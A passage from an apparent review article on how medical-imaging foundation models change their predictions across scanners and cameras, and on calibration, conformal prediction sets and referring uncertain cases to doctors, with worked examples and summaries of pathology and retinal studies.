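The AUCs were similar on most scanners, although grading was consistently somewhat worse on the Grundium scanner with the lower magnification. But when Thiringer and colleagues plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against that on another, the probabilities differed systematically for most pairs of scanners. Only the two Hamamatsu scanners gave nearly identical probabilities.

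Suppose a model estimates the probability that a breast tumour is grade 3 rather than grade 1, and the laboratory treats anything above 0.5 as grade 3.

| Slide | True grade | Probability on scanner A | Probability on scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Every probability is lower on scanner B, but the order of the slides is the same. On both scanners, the grade 3 slide scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a grade 3 and a grade 1 slide, so the AUC is 0.89. On scanner A, the model identifies all three grade 3 tumours and raises one false alarm. On scanner B, slide 4, a grade 3 tumour, scores 0.44 instead of 0.56, so the model classifies it as grade 1. A hospital that checked only the AUC after changing scanners would not detect this error.

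In this example, scanner B lowers every slide's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 0.48. Adding 0.48 back would correct this. Temperature scaling, a common way of correcting probabilities, would not help, because it divides the log-odds by a constant and so never moves a slide's probability across 0.5.

Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with real prostate biopsies. In *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners for Robust Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Cancer*, they tested an older task-specific model from the Karolinska group on 860 cores from Stavanger. The model had been trained on slides from a second scanner, and the team had set its threshold on slides from a third. Its AUC for detecting cancer was 0.982, but at that threshold it found only 51.8% of the 251 malignant cores.

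Stavanger also has its own patients, staining and pathologists, so this did not test the scanner alone. However, when the team corrected only the scanners' colours and retrained the model, its sensitivity rose to 90.4%, while the AUC barely changed (0.976). The scanner must therefore have caused much of the problem.

### Why the most stable encoders were not the most accurate

CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and the small encoder H0-mini were the most stable in the Stockholm test, but the UNI and H-Optimus encoders had the highest AUCs. The differences in AUC were small and within the margin of error for most encoders, so the stable ones may not be much worse. Still, there is good reason to expect some conflict between stability and a high AUC.

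An encoder can become stable by ignoring detail. The ResNet's embeddings of the same slide from two scanners were very close together, but so were its embeddings of different patients. It was near the bottom for match rate and did poorly on every diagnostic task. Better encoders probably have a milder version of this problem. The texture of a nucleus helps to grade a tumour, and scanners differ in how sharply they show that texture, so an encoder that is sensitive to texture is likely to be sensitive to the scanner too. Thiringer and colleagues did not test this explanation.

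CONCH and CONCHv1.5 may be stable because they were trained with captions. A caption usually describes the tissue and rarely mentions the scanner, so scanner traces do little to help the encoder match images with captions, whereas they make the self-distillation task easier. But CONCH's images also came from a wide range of publications, and Thiringer and colleagues could not separate the effect of the captions from the effect of this variety.

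Larger and newer encoders were not reliably more stable. UNI2-h did not consistently beat UNI, and H-Optimus-1 was not clearly better than H-Optimus-0. CTransPath, a much smaller encoder from 2022, was more stable than all four on some measures. This makes sense if each extra training slide was scanned only once. Such slides don't show the encoder the same tissue on two scanners, so it can't learn directly from them which differences to ignore.

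### CT scanners and retinal cameras

Scanning a patient on 13 CT machines for an experiment would expose them to too much radiation. In *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025) instead scanned a phantom, an artificial body section modelled on a real patient's scan and made of paper printed with iodine ink. They used 13 machines from four manufacturers at eight Swiss institutions, with settings as similar as the machines allowed.

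One of the encoders tested, SwinUNETR, had learned from unlabelled CT scans, as foundation models do. Its embeddings of the same cyst clustered by scanner manufacturer. A small classifier could still distinguish cysts, a metastasis, a benign growth of blood vessels and normal liver with high accuracy, even on scanners left out of its training.

The phantom has only six liver regions, so the classifier was trained and tested on the same six, and Amirian and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easy. The study is good evidence that CT encoders capture which scanner was used, but weak evidence that they can support reliable diagnosis of patients across scanners.

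The evidence for eye photographs is closer to clinical use but doesn't isolate the effect of the camera. In *From Canon to Nikon*, Tang (2026) trained classifiers on Canon photographs from a Brazilian collection, using frozen embeddings from RETFound-Green, a compact retinal foundation model, and tested them on Nikon photographs. The classifiers detected diabetic eye disease as well on the Nikon photographs (AUC 0.946) as on the Canon ones (0.940). But agreement on its severity fell from a weighted kappa of 0.692 to 0.527, and the AUC for haemorrhages fell from 0.804 to 0.569.

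The two cameras photographed different patients, and 18.6% of the Nikon images were of inadequate quality, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones, so the results don't establish that a new camera harms grading more than detection. The fall in grading also depended on the classifier. With a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, kappa on the same embeddings rose from 0.635 to 0.705. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) found that embeddings of brain scans reflected the site more strongly than the diagnosis, but again, each site had scanned different people.

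### Correcting the colours or the threshold

Researchers have proposed several ways to correct for scanner differences in pathology. None of the methods below needs experts to label slides from the new scanner. They differ mainly in how much of the model must be retrained and whether they need paired rescans (the same slides scanned on at least two machines).

Ji and colleagues used a calibration slide, a piece of glass with patches of stained material whose exact colours the manufacturer has measured. A laboratory scans the slide once, and software works out how the scanner distorts colours and corrects every later image. The team trained a grading model on UNI embeddings of the corrected images. At Stavanger, the correction reduced false alarms from about 201 to 93 of the 609 benign cores but increased missed cancers from 8 to 22. The model's agreement with pathologists on grade improved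 at all three test hospitals, though only the gain at Stavanger was statistically significant.

The method cannot correct differences in staining or focus. One of the researchers, Richard Salmon, works for PathQA, the company that makes the slide.

Moving the threshold is sometimes enough to correct for a new scanner. Foundation models are good but slow at recognising dividing cells, one of the three features in the Nottingham grade. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained small networks to imitate them. On a scanner that had supplied no training images, the small networks still ranked the cells well, but their scores often fell on the wrong side of the threshold. In one case, 35% of the cells were dividing and the network flagged only 21%.

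The correction adds one number b to the log-odds of every cell, like the 0.48 in the example above. To find b without labels, Gao and colleagues ran the foundation model on a few images from the new scanner and chose the b that satisfies

Σ σ(z + b) = Σ q

where z is the small network's log-odds for a cell, q is the foundation model's probability for the same cell, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The small network's average probability then equals the foundation model's. With five images, this worked nearly as well as a threshold chosen with expert labels for the new scanner.

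A simpler method adjusts the threshold until the network flags the same share of cells as on the old scanner. It did much worse than correcting against a foundation model when the share of dividing cells changed, which could easily happen at a hospital with more aggressive tumours. But correcting against a foundation model requires that model's own threshold to be sound. UNI's was unusually low, and correcting a network against it gained almost nothing. The three scanners had also scanned different tumours, so the gains may partly come from correcting for differences other than the scanner.

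### Learning from paired rescans

Paired rescans make it possible to teach a model directly that two images show the same tissue. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, left the encoder frozen and changed only how the pooling and classifier layers learn. In simplified form, the training loss is

L = L_task + λ·(L_tile + L_score)

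L_task is the usual penalty for wrong answers. L_tile pulls together the embeddings of the same spot on two scanners and pushes apart those of different patients. L_score is the squared difference between the model's final scores for two scans of the same slide. The weight λ sets how much L_tile and L_score count, and if it is too high, the model becomes consistent across scanners but less accurate. The best value varied from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and the task, so users need separate data to choose λ.

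The team used 2,875 patients to test models that predict survival in bowel cancer. Each patient had one slide prepared and scanned in Britain and another stained in Norway and scanned on five machines, so the images differed by laboratory as well as by scanner. With the extra terms, the models classified patients much more consistently, and for seven of the eight encoders they also predicted survival significantly better. A second task was to predict whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. There, the AUC with Virchow2 rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and the model's predictions for different images of the same patient agreed 97% of the time, up from 80%.

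Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, had earlier added a similar contrastive term when training models to predict a mutation in lung cancer, and it made predictions vary less between scanners. UNI seemed unaffected by the scanner in their two-dimensional plots, but the term made its predictions more consistent too, so the scanner had an effect that the plots didn't show.

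Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, use paired rescans only once, to learn how scanners shift embeddings. Their program can then correct a slide from a single scan. For each region, it compares the slide's other regions with similar tissue from a reference scanner, estimates how far the slide's scanner has shifted their embeddings, and subtracts the predicted shift from the region's own embedding.

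The slide itself contributes little to the correction. When Hou and Huang took the comparison regions from an unrelated slide on the same scanner, the correction kept more than 90% of its benefit. For one of their two encoders, a simpler correction brought the embeddings closer together.

### Changing the encoder

Unlike the repairs above, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* adjusts the encoder itself. It adds small layers with less than 5% as many parameters as the encoder. The training images show 46 types of human tissue with 13 stains on seven scanners, and the encoder learns to recognise the same spot across stains and scanners. Two scanners and three stains were kept out of training. The adjusted encoders matched the same tissue almost perfectly across scanners, including these two, but that tissue had appeared in training.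 Several encoders also led to worse calibration on other tasks, so stable embeddings don't guarantee reliable probabilities.

H0-mini is a small encoder trained to reproduce the output of a larger one, H-Optimus-0, a process called distillation. Its developers designed the process to improve robustness as well as speed. In Thiringer and colleagues' test, H0-mini's predictions were more consistent across scanners than H-Optimus-0's, but its probabilities still shifted noticeably between scanners.

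| Repair | Paired rescans | What has to be trained | Main reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration slide (Ji and colleagues) | No | The grading model, on corrected images | Kappa for grade with UNI at Stavanger: 0.547 to 0.670 |
| Threshold correction (Gao and colleagues) | No | Nothing | F1 score for dividing cells, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value: 0.725 to 0.762 and 0.765 to 0.801 in two networks |
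| Extra loss terms (Henriksen and colleagues) | For training | Pooling and classifier layers | Same survival class across a patient's images: from 85–91% to over 93% for six of eight encoders |
| Single-slide calibration (Hou and Huang) | For training | A small correction program | Distance between embeddings from different scanners: 16–39% smaller |
| Contrastive fine-tuning (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*) | For training | Add-on layers in the encoder, then the classifiers | Same tissue found across scanners: from 75–98% to over 99% |
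| Distillation (H0-mini) | No | A new, smaller encoder | Steadier answers than H-Optimus-0, but shifting probabilities |

Henriksen and colleagues have the strongest results, because they tested whole predictions on thousands of patients and accuracy improved along with consistency. Their method suits a developer who is still building a model and can have slides rescanned. A hospital that has bought a finished model cannot retrain it, but if it can change the threshold, it could rescan a few hundred old slides on a new machine and compare the model's predictions before relying on them.

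None of these teams has shown that a repair makes tumour grades more consistent when only the scanner changes. The Iraqi biopsies would suit this test, since each slide has a grade and three scans. Hou and Huang planned to use them, but at most six patients met their training requirements, below the minimum of ten they had set.

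## Can the model's probabilities be believed?

In the earlier example, the model placed a man's biopsy in grade 2 with a probability of 55%, but it also gave grades 3 to 5 a combined 29%. For a doctor considering surveillance, the 29% may matter more than the 55%. It is useful only if about 29 in 100 men given that figure really have a tumour of grade 3 or higher, and a new scanner alone can shift the probabilities a model gives.

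### Thresholds and harm

Suppose a patient has the disease with probability p. A positive answer is then wrong with probability 1 − p, and a negative answer is wrong with probability p. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, counting harm to the patient as well as money. A positive answer has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)·C_FA < p·C_miss, which means

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

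The right-hand side is the best decision threshold. If a miss is 19 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%. A doctor who uses this threshold accepts up to 19 false alarms for every case found.

People weigh these harms differently. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate. Clinicians from different countries suggested risk thresholds from 5% to 40%. Patients differ too. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would agree to a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This means he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

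The man with the grade 2 result might consider an untreated grade 3 tumour three times as bad as unnecessary surgery. Treatment is then the better choice for him if the chance of a higher grade is above 25%. The model's estimate is 29%, which favours treatment even though grade 2 is the most probable grade. But if only 15% of men with the same estimate turn out to have a higher grade, surveillance is the better choice.

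Van Calster and colleagues recommend judging a model by its net benefit, which takes the harms into account:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n)·t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n people, and t is the threshold. In the earlier screening example, the model found 9 cancers among 1,000 women and raised 99 false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, each false alarm is subtracted as 1/19 of a cancer found, so the net benefit is 9 − 99/19, or about 3.8 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalling every woman would find all 10 cancers but raise 990 false alarms, giving a net benefit of about −42 per 1,000 women.

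### Measuring calibration

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the model's answers into bins by the probability it gave them, and compare each bin's average probability with the share of answers that were correct:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N)·|acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc_m is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf_m is their average predicted probability. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to its answers on 100 cases and gets 80 right, then assigns 60% to its answers on another 100 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and each bin holds half of the cases, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

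The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not. (With several grades, researchers add or average the squares over all of them.) In the example it is 0.21. Changing the probabilities to 80% and 55% would bring the ECE down to zero but the Brier score only to 0.204, because the model would still give wrong answers the same probabilities as right ones. A good Brier score therefore requires accuracy as well as calibration, whereas a model that is right half the time can get a perfect ECE by giving every answer 50%.

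Averaging can also hide large errors in rare grades. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to each of its answers on 500 tumours and is right about 450, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. It calls 50 of these tumours grade 5 and is right about only 25 of them, but it is right about 425 of the other 450. When this model reports grade 5 with 90% probability, a doctor should treat the probability as 50%. The ECE is still zero because the model is slightly underconfident about the common grades, where it is right about 94% of the time, and this offsets its overconfidence about grade 5.

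Checking each grade separately would reveal this, but rare grades have few cases to check. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested a prostate model on 794 Swedish biopsies, of which only 48 were grade 5. The model graded 30 of the 48 correctly, or about 63%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

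Another weakness is that studies with several classes often calculate the ECE from only the most probable answer. In the man's result, this would test the 55% for grade 2 but not the 29% for the higher grades.

### Temperature scaling

To correct a model's probabilities after training, temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw score z_i for each grade i by one number, the temperature T, before the scores become probabilities:

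p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Neither changes which grade is most probable. Developers choose the temperature on a held-out set of labelled cases, usually by minimising the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct grade.

If all 200 answers in the worked example were to yes-or-no questions, a temperature of 1.6 would lower the model's 90% probabilities to 80% and its 60% probabilities to 56%. The ECE would fall from 0.075 to less than 0.01.

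This temperature is right only where the model is as overconfident as it was on the held-out cases, so those cases have to resemble the ones the model will see in use, as Huang and Razavian also warn. At another hospital, the model might be right about only 65 of the 100 cases to which it first gave 90%, and the corrected figure of 80% would still be far too high. A single temperature also cannot correct the grade 5 problem above, because raising it would make the model even less confident about the common grades.

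### Are the most accurate models the best calibrated?

Most comparisons of pathology foundation models measure only accuracy. *SCALE* (2026) describes calibration as missing from every standard evaluation protocol, which is a slight exaggeration, since Thiringer and colleagues measured it in their scanner test.

Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, measured both in seven pathology encoders, including UNI, Virchow2 and CONCH, and in CLIP, which was trained on general images and captions. Koyun kept the encoders frozen and trained a linear classifier on their embeddings for each of six datasets of tissue tiles, using between 1% and 100% of the labelled training tiles.

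With all the labels, the models with the highest AUC also tended to be the best calibrated after temperature scaling (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.52). With 1% of the labels, the correlation was −0.24 (confidence interval −0.54 to 0.36), so AUC was no longer a useful guide to calibration. H-Optimus-0, for example, had the highest AUC on a lymph-node dataset (0.982) but ranked seventh in calibration. On three datasets, CLIP had the lowest AUC but the best calibration. Its good calibration was of little use on one of them, where it put 92% of the tiles in a single class.

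This should concern laboratories that grade rare tumours, because they have few labels. But the result depends on how strongly training penalises large weights in the classifier, and Koyun kept this penalty fixed in the main test. When Koyun varied it on three of the datasets, the contrast between few and many labels shrank with a weaker penalty and reversed with a stronger one. The AUC ranking hardly changed. PRISM also covers only single tiles, so it leaves out the pooling step of a grading pipeline.

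Temperature scaling had mixed results. On a breast dataset with 1% of the labels, it reduced H-Optimus-0's ECE from 0.465 to 0.020, but it did not reduce the ECE in 49 of the 288 combinations of model, dataset and share of labels. The classifiers were underconfident in 252 of the 288 combinations, the opposite of the worked example. Koyun attributes much of this underconfidence to the penalty on large weights.

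Huang and Razavian compared encoders trained on retinal photographs, pathology images or chest X-rays with more general ones, also using frozen encoders and linear classifiers. Before any correction, the specialised encoders were mostly better calibrated, with some exceptions. On tiles from about 30 types of cancer, UNI had an ECE of 0.070, compared with 0.015 for a DINOv2 encoder trained on everyday images. Temperature scaling improved both, but UNI was still worse calibrated (0.022 against 0.007). UNI was also much more accurate, which gave it the better Brier score (0.26 against 0.41).

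The original RETFound had the opposite problem. Its probabilities were fairly well calibrated but not very informative. On photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, it had the lowest expected calibration error of five encoders (0.048) but the worst Brier score (0.73). A model that gave each of the five stages the same probability would score 0.80.

Huang and Razavian conclude that recalibration does not close the gaps between models, so the choice of encoder matters. Their comparison before and after temperature scaling needs some caution, though. The accuracy they report for DINOv2 on the diabetic photographs fell from 81% to 73%, but temperature scaling cannot change which answer is most probable. Something else must have differed between the two versions, perhaps the training of the classifier.

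### Taking the correction to another hospital

Huang and Razavian chose each temperature on held-out images from the dataset they were testing. Koyun also tested temperatures chosen elsewhere, training classifiers to separate tumour from normal lymph-node tissue at one hospital and testing them at another, for all 20 ordered pairs of five hospitals. A temperature chosen at the first hospital worsened calibration at the second in 16% of the tests.

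In four other pairings, the task changed too. For example, one classifier was trained to tell two kinds of bowel polyp apart and then tested on finding tumours in lymph nodes. AUCs in these pairings were close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing, and the reused temperature made calibration worse in 61% of the tests.

A hospital would not knowingly use a polyp classifier on lymph nodes, so the 16% is closer to what it could expect. Even that may be optimistic for grading. The lymph-node task was easy, with average AUCs above 0.96 for every encoder except CLIP. Koyun also gave each hospital equal numbers of tumour and normal tiles, whereas disease is more common at some real hospitals than at others.

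More labels from the first hospital usually improved calibration at the second hospital if the classifier's AUC there was above about 0.85, and usually made it worse if the AUC was lower. A likely reason is that extra labels make a classifier more confident, which helps only if its predictions are mostly right.

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays would work on another, using two ordinary networks rather than foundation models. The networks were underconfident on 202 images from the original collection, so the best temperatures were below 1. On the second collection, these temperatures raised the average confidence of wrong answers for both networks and both diseases, in one case from 72% to 76%. Some increase was inevitable, because a temperature below 1 raises the confidence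 of every answer, but the ECE hardly changed, so there was no improvement in calibration to offset it.

Foundation models may still be the better starting point. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including ones that used mammograms from different scanners and retinal photographs from different places. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch when tested on images that differed from the training data. Most of these foundation models were trained on everyday images, so the result may not apply equally to UNI or Virchow2.

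Roschewitz and colleagues also found a simple way to improve calibration on shifted images. Before choosing the temperature, they added photographs of unrelated textures to the held-out set, about one for every ten ordinary images. This probably worked by making the models less confident overall, but it often made calibration worse on images like those used in training.

### A set of grades instead of one

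Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For the man with the grade 2 result, the set might be {grade 2, grade 3}. A simple version works like this:

1. Collect some cases with known grades that played no part in training, say 99.
2. Give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct grade.
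3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.80.
4. For a new patient, include every grade whose score would be 0.80 or lower, which means every grade with a probability of at least 20%.

Grade 2 has 55% and grade 3 has 24%, so both go into the set. The other grades all fall below 20%.

The method guarantees that P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where Y is the correct grade, C(X) is the set for image X, and α is the accepted error rate, here 10%. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier cases, the score of his correct grade is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the sets will be larger.

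Olsson and colleagues applied a version of this method to prostate grading, using a model built from ordinary neural networks. The table covers the 354 malignant biopsies in their main test. For each biopsy, the method gives a set of possible grades, which should contain the correct grade 80% of the time.

| True grade | Biopsies | Correct without sets | Set with only the correct grade | Set with several grades, including the correct one | Wrong or empty set |
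|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 146 | 97 | 44 | 31 |
| 2 | 62 | 29 | 8 | 36 | 18 |
| 3 | 31 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 6 |
| 4 | 41 | 20 | 6 | 27 | 8 |
| 5 | 48 | 30 | 18 | 24 | 6 |

When the model gave a single grade, it was wrong about 19 of the 31 grade 3 tumours. When it gave a set of possible grades instead, the set left out the correct grade for 6 of them, but it contained only the correct grade for just 3. The sets also reflected how much experts disagree. For the 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded for Egevad and colleagues, the sets included 83% of the specialists' individual grades.

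Sets with more than one grade typically contained two. A hospital could refer slides with a set such as {grade 2, grade 3} to a pathologist for another look. The set is not enough to decide treatment, because the European guideline gives different advice on surveillance for the two grades. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, point out that sets are even less useful for yes-or-no questions, where the set {benign, malignant} includes every possible answer.

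Wide sets can also make the method look better than it is. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (Hu, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four tasks in breast and lung cancer, with classifiers that used pathology foundation models, gene activity or both. When the most probable answer was wrong, the set still contained the correct one 73–87% of the time. But the sets held two to two and a half classes on average, and the two breast cancer tasks had only three and four classes, so sets this wide catch many errors simply because they exclude few classes.

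Better calibration does not necessarily make prediction sets smaller. Huang and Razavian found that temperature scaling did not shrink them, but more accurate pathology and chest X-ray encoders did. RETFound gave only a slight improvement in most cases.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over patients, not this man's chance of being in grade 2 or 3, which is 79% by the model's figures. A hospital could also reach 90% with sets that contain the correct grade for 840 of 900 men with grades 1 to 4 but only 60 of 100 men with grade 5. Mehrtens and colleagues saw this pattern in photographs of skin lesions. The sets achieved the promised overall rate, but contained the correct answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for ordinary moles.

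One remedy is to run the procedure separately for each grade, as Olsson and colleagues did, but their 837 calibration biopsies included only 24 of grade 5. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) explains that small numbers are a problem because the guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, while a real hospital collects one and keeps using it. In their test on images of colon tissue, 19% of calibration sets with 10 images led to a rate below 85% instead of the promised 90%. This did not happen with 200 images.

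A new scanner breaks the guarantee in a different way, because its images don't come from the same population as the calibration images. Suppose a tumour is grade 3 and the new scanner lowers the model's probability for that grade from 24% to 15%. The score rises from 0.76 to 0.85, above the limit of 0.80, so the correct grade drops out of the set. If this happens often, the sets miss the correct grade more than 10% of the time.

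Olsson and colleagues scanned 449 slides on two machines, so that only the scanner differed. They trained the model on images from one machine and used prediction sets to separate cancer from benign tissue. The error rate stayed within the accepted limit on images from that machine, but exceeded it on images from the other at every limit they tried.

The prediction sets may grow when images are unfamiliar, but not necessarily by enough. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) reports larger sets on mammograms from an outside hospital, but these sets still fell short of the guaranteed rate much more often than sets for mammograms from the original source. A change in patients can also break the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues broke it on lymph-node images just by changing the proportions of tumour and normal tissue.

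Detecting such a mismatch takes few cases. Olsson and colleagues needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, and 10 to 12 when the laboratory had changed as well. Restoring the guarantee takes more data; Mehrtens and colleagues used 1,000 images from the new hospitals to restore it for tumour detection. A separate guarantee for grade 5 would be much harder to restore because grade 5 biopsies are rare. If they were as rare as in Olsson and colleagues' main test, a hospital that wanted 200 of them for calibration would have to collect about 3,300 biopsies.

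## Can uncertain cases be passed to doctors, and do doctors catch the remaining errors?

A hospital can use selective prediction, in which a model answers only the cases it is more certain about and refers the rest to a doctor. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 40 of them are among the 200 cases it is least certain about. If those 200 go to a doctor, the model makes 10 errors in the other 800, so its error rate on the cases it answers falls from 5% to 1.25%.

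If the errors were spread evenly, the 200 referred cases would contain only 10 of them. The model would still get 40 of the remaining 800 wrong, or 5%, so doctors would have read a fifth of the cases without lowering the error rate in the rest. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore behave very differently under referral, as *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out.

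Referral depends on how a model ranks its cases by confidence, so better calibration may not help. For yes-or-no questions, recalibrating with temperature scaling changes the confidences but not their order, so a hospital that refers the least certain fifth of cases would refer the same ones as before.

Comparing several models can improve the ranking. Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues graded the PANDA prostate biopsies with five frozen encoders, including Virchow2 and UNI2-h (*Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, 2026). They averaged the five sets of probabilities and measured how spread out the average was across the grades. If one model gives grade 2 a probability of 90% and another gives grade 3 a probability of 90%, each model is confident on its own, but their average is split almost evenly between the two grades, so the slide goes to a pathologist.

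As the team referred more slides, the error rate on the rest fell. A wrongly graded slide had higher uncertainty than a correctly graded one about 82% of the time. But the test slides came from the same collection as the training slides, and errors that all the models share can't be detected from disagreement between them. For example, GleasonAI, UNI and Virchow2 all classified the Iraqi slide with high-grade cancer as benign.

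### Confident errors

A model that relies on a shortcut can be confident and wrong. The classifier in the earlier example had learned that nine in ten tiles from one hospital were benign. It would call a doubtful tile from that hospital benign with 90% confidence, so it wouldn't refer the tile, even though a pathologist would want a second look. If shortcuts left only 4 of the 50 errors among the 200 least certain cases, referring those cases would raise the error rate among accepted cases from 5% to 5.75%.

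*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) reports a similar result for RETFound, which was used to find diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a specialist. On photographs from the collection used for training, the model passed 73 of 366 cases to doctors and missed no diseased eye among the rest. On a second collection, it missed 519 diseased eyes after passing on about a fifth of the cases. A version trained on that collection missed 72 at the same referral rate. The first model's probabilities were poorly calibrated on the second collection, but the main problem was that its uncertainty no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

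### How RetinaGuard sets its threshold

A hospital also has to decide how certain a model must be before it can answer alone. Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *RetinaGuard*, built a system that makes this decision for eye photographs:

1. A quality check measures features such as sharpness and contrast, and refers photographs that look too unusual.
2. RETFound decides whether the eye is normal and looks for 24 diseases.
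3. The program runs RETFound 20 more times with random parts of the network switched off, to see how much the answer changes.
4. If the extra information seems worth the computing time, a second network gives its own diagnosis.
5. A small program combines this evidence into a risk that RETFound's decision is unsafe. RetinaGuard accepts the decision if the risk is at or below a threshold, and otherwise refers the patient.

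A decision counts as unsafe if RETFound wrongly labels an eye as normal or abnormal, or misses any disease that is present. This definition is strict, since a decision that correctly flags an eye as abnormal is still unsafe if RETFound misses a second disease.

The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a relative of the method that produces sets of possible grades. The team runs the system on n labelled photographs that played no part in training. It raises the threshold as far as it can while keeping

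(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of unsafe decisions the system accepts and α is the chosen limit. With 384 photographs and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 18, because 19/385 is just under 5% and 20/385 is just over. If new patients come from the same population, the expected share of unsafe acceptances is then at most 5%.

That 5% limit is a share of all patients, including those the system refers. RetinaGuard accepted about 241 of 640 test photographs at this setting, and about 35 of those decisions were unsafe. The unsafe decisions were about 5.5% of all the photographs, close to the limit, but about one in seven of the decisions no doctor would have checked.

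Sulman and colleagues also compared RetinaGuard with two simpler methods on two versions of RETFound, one fine-tuned better than the other. Each method could refer 20% of the photographs.

| | Weaker RETFound | Stronger RETFound |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe decisions before referral | 280 | 229 |
| Caught by referring the least confident | 88 | 68 |
| Caught by calibrated uncertainty | 83 | 70 |
| Caught by RetinaGuard | 119 | 82 |

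Random referral would have caught 56 and 46. RetinaGuard was clearly better than the simpler methods with the weaker model, but its lead with the stronger one could be due to chance. The second network helps most when it is right about cases where RETFound is confident but wrong. With the stronger RETFound, however, both networks were wrong on 160 of the 229 unsafe cases. Even the best result fell far short of catching 40 errors out of 50, as in the example, because RetinaGuard left 147 of the 229 unsafe decisions among the accepted cases.

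### A new camera or a blurred photograph

RetinaGuard's guarantee failed on photographs from other cameras and a different population. It responded to the change by referring 87.4% of them, but unsafe acceptances still made up 6.8% of all photographs, more than half of the 12.6% it accepted. Some of these unsafe acceptances may not be real errors, because the labels came from doctors' keywords and were unreliable. The test also cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of the patients.

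When the team severely blurred the test photographs, 72% of RETFound's decisions became unsafe, yet the average estimated risk fell from 0.357 to 0.125. A severely blurred photograph shows few signs of disease, which may be why the system treated it as an easy case. Across all types of damage, the quality check reduced the highest rate of unsafe acceptances from 53.1% of all photographs to 28.0%, which occurred under severe loss of contrast. The check helped because it examines the photograph itself and doesn't depend on RETFound's confidence.

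### Which measure of uncertainty works best?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of measuring or expressing uncertainty on more than 242,000 eye photographs from 32 datasets. No method was best for all three diseases. The study used frozen encoders, including RETFound-Green, and measured what share of cases a model could keep with an error rate of 5% or less.

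The simplest method measures uncertainty by the probability of the model's most likely answer. With a general-purpose DINOv2 encoder, it let the model keep 43.7% of glaucoma cases rather than pass them to doctors, but only 4.7% of cases in the test for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. A second method averages the model's answers over 20 altered copies of each photograph and treats variation between them as uncertainty. It raised these shares to 60.8% and 57.3%. For diabetic eye disease, however, the second method ranked cases worse than the simplest one, and no method let any of the models keep more than 6% of cases.

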